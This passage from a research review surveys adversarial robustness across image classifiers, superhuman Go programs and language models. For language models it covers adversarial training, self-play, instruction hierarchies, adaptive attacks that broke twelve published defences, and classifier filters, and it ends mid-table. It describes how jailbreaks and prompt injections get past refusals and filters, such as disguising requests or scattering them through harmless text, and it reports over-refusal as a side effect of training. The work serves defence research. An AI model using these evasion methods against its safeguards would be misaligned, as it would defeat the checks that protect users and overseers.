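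Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attributed the gap to a shortage of training examples. They studied two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. A learner can classify new points with 99% accuracy after seeing a single example. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the same accuracy requires at most on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

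The reason is that a rule learned from one example consists mostly of noise, since each coordinate has a signal of about 1 and noise of about $d^{1/4}$. On ordinary points the noise in different coordinates largely cancels, leaving a total signal of about $d$. But an attacker can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction does harm, and together the shifts reduce that total by about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$, which is more than $d$ when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so about $\sqrt{d}$ examples bring it down to the size of the signal. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

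Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 failed in the way this account predicts. Schmidt and colleagues' model learned to label nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but it got only 47% of attacked test images right, compared with 87% of unaltered ones. More data isn't always necessary, though. For points whose coordinates are all either +1 or −1, a rule that first rounds each coordinate is robust without extra examples. That may explain why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, were so much easier. The min-max method may also waste data, because it trains on small neighbourhoods around individual examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that this uses the examples inefficiently.

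Robustness may also require larger models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured it by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the noise in their labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

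$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can fit $n$ examples with about $n$ parameters, but it needs about $nd$ to fit them smoothly, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained models at the time had at most about a billion. They called this estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs.

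The theorem also relies on isoperimetry, the assumption that a smooth function of the data is close to its average almost everywhere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and gets a weaker bound, without the factor $d$. Both bounds give a minimum size but don't guarantee that a model of that size will be robust. Size also mattered in experiments. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks learned to give every image the same label.

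Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers' weakness to adversarial examples comes from the data. Images contain faint patterns that do help predict the label, but a tiny change can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over these fragile patterns.

In one experiment, researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category, then relabelled the image with that category. To a person, the images looked wrongly labelled. A new model trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when the researchers chose the new categories by a fixed rule, so that the visible content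 of each image pointed to a wrong answer.

On this account, more ordinary data would only give the model more evidence that the fragile patterns are useful, so making it robust requires stopping it from using them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that this can work. They rebuilt the training images so that mainly the patterns used by a robust model stayed informative, and ordinary training on those images then produced a fairly robust classifier.

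Fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, since useful patterns should also support learning good representations by themselves.

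All of these causes could operate at once. None of them makes robustness impossible in principle, but they suggest that it requires more data, larger models and possibly some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers have now gone a long way toward meeting these requirements on CIFAR-10.

### A decade on CIFAR-10

The best robust accuracy rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 65% in early 2021 and 71% in 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%. The paper's model also classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so robustness has improved since 2017 without a loss of ordinary accuracy.

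Progress then stopped, at least on the main leaderboard, RobustBench, where the 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026. A modified version of that model, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 models from the same leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024, so the standstill may partly reflect a loss of interest.

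Bunzel also calculated how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. The 98 models averaged 87.49%, which is 12 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier and about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. For a language model, the comparable loss would be worse answers or more refusals of harmless requests.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone would finish the job. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images each, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for training images of perfect quality, becomes

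$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The record model took a little over $10^{21}$, so this estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold, and better training methods could make it obsolete.

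Three members of the research team, and GPT-4, then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model had got wrong. Assuming that people would have got all the other images right, the three humans' average accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. They failed on some images because the attack had left no recognisable object, and on others because the image now clearly showed something else, which made the original label wrong.

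The plateau may therefore be partly due to a flaw in the benchmark, which allows some changes that alter the right answer. But Bartoldson and colleagues judged only 727 of the 2,629 images the model got wrong to be invalid. Excluding those 727, the model scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%. This comparison favours people, since the attack was designed to fool the network.

### Hardening superhuman Go programs

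The rules of Go decide who has won, so a program's failure can't be excused on the grounds that the picture was changed, as an image classifier's might be. Go is also a finite game if the rules forbid repeated positions, so each side has a perfect strategy. Therefore, no theorem like those about language models rules out a Go program without exploitable weaknesses.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but in work published in 2023, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The opponent was otherwise weak enough to lose to human amateurs. It won with a "cyclic" attack: it got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo misjudged the danger. People can learn to carry out this attack and to defend against it.

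Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written cyclic positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker against the program and then training the program against that attacker. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's vulnerability came from its original design.

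They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could query the program's network but couldn't see its weights. The results depended on the program's number of "visits", a measure of how far it searched before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
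|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
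| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeated positions to stop it from recovering. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but the researchers soon found another cyclic attack that worked.

The defended programs did very well against attacks they had been trained on. The version trained on hand-written positions never lost to the original attacker. After nine rounds, the final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers in the series, as long as it could do a small amount of search. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they retrained models to avoid the word "purple".

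To a person, the new cyclic attacks were minor variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general idea, which human amateurs pick up easily. The vision transformer failed too, so the original network design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

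The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table almost always lost once the program searched more deeply, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that depth. But training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, and training the final attacker in the series took 26%. Because defending against any one attack takes little computing power, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle was the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the program to resist them.

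### What carries over to language models

The CIFAR-10 figures don't predict how robust a language model can be. The theories behind them depend on distances between images and on small changes that don't change the correct label. Text has no comparable set $S$, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, while a complete rewrite can preserve its purpose. A developer can still write down the min-max objective for text, but can train only on attacks that have been found, as the Go researchers did.

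Some differences favour language models. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of ten labels for every image, whereas a language model can decline a request it finds suspicious, although it will then also refuse some harmless ones. The standard image attacks also use the model's weights to calculate each step. Companies that offer a model only through their own servers can keep the weights secret, though the attacks on Go programs succeeded without them.

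The Go results are harder to set aside because they undercut the common hopes that a capable enough model will become robust without special effort and that developers will run out of attacks to patch. KataGo was already far better than any human when a very weak player learned to beat it. After nine rounds of training against a single kind of attack, in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, new versions of that attack still worked. But nine rounds is not many, and a company that can generate attacks cheaply could run far more rounds on a language model.

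## How well does adversarial training work on language models?

Adversarial training uses the same loop of attack and retraining on text as on images. However, searching for attacks on text is slow, and it is often unclear whether an attack has succeeded, whereas a computer can search for attacks on images quickly and check the results exactly.

### Searching through text

Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. A program can calculate a helpful direction in the space of input vectors, but it must then move to the vector of a real token, which may undo the gain. In practice it tries many substitutions and keeps the best. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, one widely used search takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a single attack string of only 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps per image on CIFAR-10.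 Rando and colleagues add that such searches usually produce gibberish, while many successful attacks rely on role play, persuasion or long conversations, which are hard to optimise automatically.

Harm has no formal definition, so the search for adversarial prompts usually targets a proxy, such as a response that begins by agreeing to help, and another language model judges the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of attack on seven models and found that the models' ranking depended on how success was measured. A faulty judge can do more damage in training than in a test, because training reinforces any output that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

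### Training on optimised strings

The most direct method is to find attacks and train on them. For each harmful request $x$, a program searches for a string $s$ that makes a harmful answer likely. The developer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make a refusal $r$ likely instead, while also training on ordinary questions $u$ with good answers $v$:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, s)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big]$$

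The second term keeps the model useful, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Longer adversarial strings make stronger attacks but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short strings is enough to defend against long ones. They trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token strings cut the attack success rate, measured as the share of 100 harmful requests for which the attack worked, by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

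Fu and colleagues also proved a related result for a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. If the developer corrupts $m$ examples during training and the attacker later corrupts $M$, the part of their error bound that depends on these numbers is proportional to

$$\frac{M^2}{m^4}$$

An attacker who quadruples $M$ makes this 16 times as large, but the developer can cancel the increase by doubling $m$. The length needed in training therefore grows only as the square root of the attack's length.

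The real models followed this pattern when the attacker used the same search method as the developer. With other methods for finding strings, the pattern held for only some models, partly because training had almost completely stopped two of these methods from working. Training protected less well against an attack in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. Under that attack, Vicuna-7B complied with 84% of requests before training and 42% to 55% after, and longer training strings didn't help. Training on short strings therefore defends efficiently against longer strings, but less well against attacks of a different type.

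Some models resist optimised strings without having trained on them. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compared 13 open models. Six had gone through preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, and seven had only learned to imitate example conversations. The researchers searched for 20-token strings that would each work on 25 harmful requests. The imitation-trained models refused many harmful requests when asked plainly, but the search easily found strings that made them comply. Those strings had almost no effect on the other six models. Even strings found on Llama-2-13B-Chat, one of the six, raised that model's rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average.

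This is encouraging, because two training methods that looked similar on ordinary requests differed greatly under attack. But Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and a failed search doesn't show that no working string exists. In Qi and colleagues' tests, optimised strings worked against the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat on 65.6% of one set of requests. Several of the preference-optimised models had also had extensive human red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, so the training algorithm may not be the only reason they resisted attacks.

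### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

Since searching over tokens is slow, several methods search over continuous numbers instead. In continuous adversarial training, a program adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the vectors that represent the prompt $x$, and chooses it to make a harmful answer $y$ more likely and a refusal $r$ less likely:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

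The developer then adjusts the weights to lower this value. Latent adversarial training does the same with the activations inside the model. Both methods can follow the gradient directly, as image attacks do, and both cover many inputs that no user could type. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) extends continuous training by automatically giving more weight to the attacks that the model handles worst.

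Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, focus on the model's response. The developer records the model's activations while it processes harmful answers, then trains it so that its activations on such text no longer resemble the recorded ones. The developer also trains it on harmless text to keep its activations on that text roughly the same. If this works, a model that starts a harmful answer can't continue it coherently, whatever the prompt was.

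All these methods start from a limited set of harmful examples. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why models that resist elaborate attacks can still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. Even if a program finds the worst small change to every prompt in the training set, the set leaves out large parts of ordinary language. They call this omission the distribution gap.

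To fill it, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document instead of writing only from left to right. They gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that might have produced that answer. For each behaviour they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and ran continuous adversarial training around those. They tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column measures over-refusal by the share of harmless but alarming-looking questions in the *XSTest* test that the model still answered.

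| Training method | Broken by optimised strings | Broken by random variations | Broken by diffusion-written prompts | Broken by any attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT (strings and continuous) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
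| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The circuit-breaker model's training data included the *XSTest* questions, so its score in the last column can't be compared with the others. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours with the new method, compared with 75% with MixAT and 93% with continuous training.

The comparison is tilted towards MixAT, however, because the attack that broke all the other methods used the same technique that had produced MixAT's training prompts. Against other attacks, MixAT did about as well as the other methods or slightly better. The result shows that earlier methods had missed a large class of fluent prompts, and that training can remove much of that weakness. MixAT might still be no better than they are against an attack that nobody had thought of.

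Hu and colleagues also prove that their training objective differs from the true average risk by at most $2K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and real ones. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for natural language as a whole. Even if $\varepsilon$ were zero, the guarantee would cover only the average over prompts, and an attacker can succeed with a single bad prompt.

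### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as the model learns, so self-play trains the attacker too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both roles. Each round starts with a simple request, which is harmful half the time. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous. As the defender, it then responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the exchange. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, the attacker gains what the defender loses, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

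A theorem supports the method by showing that, at a Nash equilibrium, no prompt gets a response that scores as harmful. An equilibrium here means that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The theorem assumes that harmful responses score below zero and a bare refusal scores exactly zero. The defender could always refuse everything and score zero, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and make the defender's score negative, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

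This would amount to eliminating adversarial prompts only if the attacker could produce every possible prompt, the judge never made mistakes, and training reached the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The score is also an average over the defender's random responses, so good answers could offset an occasional harmful one.

In practice, self-play made the models safer but fell far short of the theorem's guarantee. On the adversarial prompts in *WildJailbreak*, Qwen2.5-14B originally gave harmful responses 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. One reason for the difference is that self-play keeps the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a model that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted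 for more than 30%.

The trained models did much worse against an automated attacker that planned over several turns of conversation. Training reduced the attacker's success rate only from 76% to 66% against Qwen2.5-14B, and from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter version. Each self-play game had consisted of one prompt and one response.

### Ranking instructions by source

None of these methods teaches a model whose instructions to follow, which is the central problem in prompt injection. Model developers address this with an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version ranks instructions from the model's maker first, then those from the application's developer, then the user's, and last any material returned by the model's tools, such as a web page.

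Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Start with every response the model could give, and call this collection $R_0$. Then go down the ranking one source at a time, writing $S_k$ for the responses that would satisfy source number $k$. The responses still allowed after that source are

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap S_k, \quad \text{unless nothing is left, in which case } R_k = R_{k-1}$$

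The model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Under this rule alone, the model would still follow any command in an email that no higher-ranked instruction forbids, so it also has to learn that emails are normally information to read rather than commands to follow.

Researchers have tried several ways to teach models which instructions take priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes methods that separate instructions from data with special markers, train on pairs of better and worse responses, or add a signal to every token showing its source. It also cites a benchmark on which open models scored only about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

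Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions, where a short program could check whether the model had followed the higher-ranked one. That instruction was typically to keep a PIN secret or to write only in a certain format. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote a lower-ranked message designed to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It repeatedly tested the message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it based on the result, until it reached a set limit. GPT-5 Mini then trained on the final message. The attacking model's weights never changed, but its attacks got harder because they had to work against a steadily improving GPT-5 Mini.

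The average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and performance also improved on tasks quite unlike those used in training. With a written safety policy in the highest-ranking message, unsafe responses to sensitive conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The score on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%, but the score on a public set rose only from 88% to 91%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers could refine each attack after seeing the response. They succeeded on 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the retrained one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced the share of tasks on which they succeeded to 7.1%.

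This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training can work against people who adapt. But when Guo and colleagues froze the retrained model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. This happened even though the rules were simple and unambiguous, as in the Purple Problem, and came from the same families of tasks as the training data.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

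Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the strongest case against published defences. They chose 12 defences of four types: special instructions in the prompt, extra training, separate filters, and checks whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues adapted whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work. The automated methods all ran a loop in which a program proposed prompts, scored the results, kept the most promising prompts and tried to improve them. One method also used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model between attempts. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring system.

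All 12 defences failed, most with attack success rates above 90%. The three that relied on training did no better than the rest. Circuit breakers failed on every harmful request in the test. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, also failed in every case. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of injections, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The extra training did raise the median number of queries in a successful search, from 14 against the original Llama model to 37.

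The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared people with the automated search on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. Participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% of them within 800 queries each. Much of that difference comes from the number of participants, since hundreds of people could try each combination and only one had to succeed. The best participant who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

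Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. Even so, a few dozen queries is a small number. AI agents now also help people devise attacks. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards.

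### Why new defences look strong

Researchers usually test a new defence on a public list of attacks that worked on earlier models and weren't designed to beat it. The training data may also contain similar prompts, as Addepalli and colleagues suspected in their tests. Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different results, even on a model with no added defence. The fixed injection in Nasr and colleagues' benchmark never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but their adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

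Some researchers do run an optimiser against their own defence, but they often use an off-the-shelf one with a small search budget, without adapting it to the target. The attack may then fail because the search was weak. Rando and colleagues also point out that if a defence relies on a classifier similar to the AI judge that scores the test, the two will tend to miss the same harmful responses, and the defence will appear to have stopped them.

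The same pattern shows up in leading commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, so a test that used only those methods would have made the problem look nearly solved. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's responses. Newer versions weren't always more robust than older ones.

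### What training costs

A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so a robustness score means little without a measure of how useful the model remains. In Hu and colleagues' tests, most adversarial training methods cut the share of harmless *XSTest* questions that Llama-3-8B answered from 66% to about 45%. Scores on *MMLU*, a broad knowledge exam, fell much less, by under three percentage points.

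Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and the size of this effect varies widely with the method and its settings. When Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave almost no harmful responses, but the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 55.2% after training with the same method. Their own self-play method barely changed how many harmless questions the models answered, because its attacker was also rewarded for provoking needless refusals.

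Guo and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless requests disguised as forbidden ones prevented most needless refusals and reduced robustness only slightly. These requests made up about a quarter of their task types. Leaving them out of training raised the average robustness score from 94.1% to 95.7%, but it cut the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1% and a separate helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%.

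Other losses are harder to see in a safety test. Guo and colleagues' retrained model did as well as before on science and mathematics, but its responses to ordinary chat questions beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. Self-play alone cut Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on a test of general instructions from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues restored it by also training on good examples of ordinary conversation, but the rate of harmful responses on *WildJailbreak* then rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. So far, making a model more robust has usually made it worse at something else, though developers can choose what.

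### A limit, or too little effort?

The failures of the 12 defences don't show that adversarial training has reached a limit. Three of them relied on training, mainly on attacks prepared in advance, and Nasr and colleagues compare these to early image defences that failed for the same reason. They note that image models became meaningfully robust only when training optimised new attacks against them, and only against the types of attack used in training. A search that breaks a model in 37 queries is also short enough for a developer to run many times during training.

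More effort has generally helped. Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks, and Hu and colleagues' results improved as they added prompts. AI can now also help design the training. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten problems, including compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, although the scores came mainly from benchmarks.

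OpenAI has made the most visible attempt to put more effort into the attacking side. In December 2025, it described using reinforcement learning to train attackers against its Atlas browser, partly because this let it spend more computing power on searching for attacks. GPT-Red followed in July 2026 and learned by self-play against a varied group of defending models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Humans had outperformed automated attacks in Nasr and colleagues' contest nine months earlier, though the tests were different. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5 had four months before.

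A sixfold reduction in so short a time suggests that earlier models were far from any limit. But the result comes from one company's benchmark, other changes between the two models may have contributed, and the remaining failures may be harder to remove. In one series of runs, Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, and the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 54% to 22%, or by about a fifth for each doubling. At that pace, reaching 1% would take more than 200,000 prompts per behaviour, and the rate would keep falling without ever reaching zero. Two figures are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and better methods could change the pace.

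Progress may also depend on what the developer wants to prevent. A program can check whether a model has revealed a password or sent a file, so an attacker and a defender can train against each other for as long as the developer is willing to pay. Guo and colleagues suspect that such exact checks may be necessary when both sides train at scale, because otherwise the two could drift towards exploiting the judge that scores them. No program can check as exactly whether an answer about chemistry would really help someone build a weapon.

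## Can trained filters catch what the model misses?

Developers who can't make a model refuse reliably can add a second model to check the conversation. This filter screens each prompt before the model answers, or each response as the model writes it, and blocks text that it scores as harmful. It resembles the judge models that developers use in adversarial training, but it has to work during real conversations and be cheap enough to run on every request.

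### A narrower task

A filter only has to estimate the probability that a text is harmful, whereas a chatbot has to answer questions on almost any subject and follow strangers' instructions while refusing some of them. Because the filter isn't trained to please users, an attacker has less chance of exploiting a conflict between pleasing them and refusing harmful requests. A filter may also cover a single subject, such as chemical weapons. After training, the developer can still adjust the score at which the filter blocks a text, and can replace the filter without changing the model.

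*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes in detail how to train a filter. The process begins with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that describes allowed and forbidden content. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

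A model without safety training then wrote prompts and responses for each category. Other steps translated and reworded these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generated new attacks. These steps directly address mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands a style of request that its safety training never covered. Sharma and colleagues found that filters became more robust with more training data and, in general, with more kinds of rewording. The allowed categories keep the filter from blocking too many harmless requests.

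The input filter scores the prompt as a whole. The output filter produces a new score after every token,

$$p(\text{full response is harmful} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

and stops the response once the score passes a threshold. It has to judge early, because the user has already seen the earlier tokens. The surrounding software matters as well. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, until the researchers discovered a bug that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged a response.

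### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put security far ahead of convenience. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a usable product.

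The filters contributed much more to this result than safety training did. In a sample of the participants' prompts, 16% worked on a model without safety training and 14% on a model with it. Adding an input filter cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had softened many of the questions to get them past the filters.

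A later version used smaller filters. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased computation by 23.7%.

Those prompts were a fixed set, and fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a filtered model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Even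 so, they found a way through in less than a week, which the results on the 10,000 test prompts had given no reason to expect.

### Watching both sides of the conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced many of the remaining failures to the separation between the two filters. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could recognise it without the prompt. Such attacks can also worsen the answers the attacker gets. On a set of hard science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Since some attacks reduce accuracy less than others, attackers may be able to find methods that do less damage.

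The researchers replaced the two filters with one that judges each response together with its prompt. This was more expensive, so they put a cheaper filter in front of it and passed on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the model's own activations. At token $t$ it computes

$$\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all layers, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

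The probe needs careful training because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin identically, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless, but still heavily penalised confident false alarms. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system combines the two scores.

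The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Computing cost relative to the first system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
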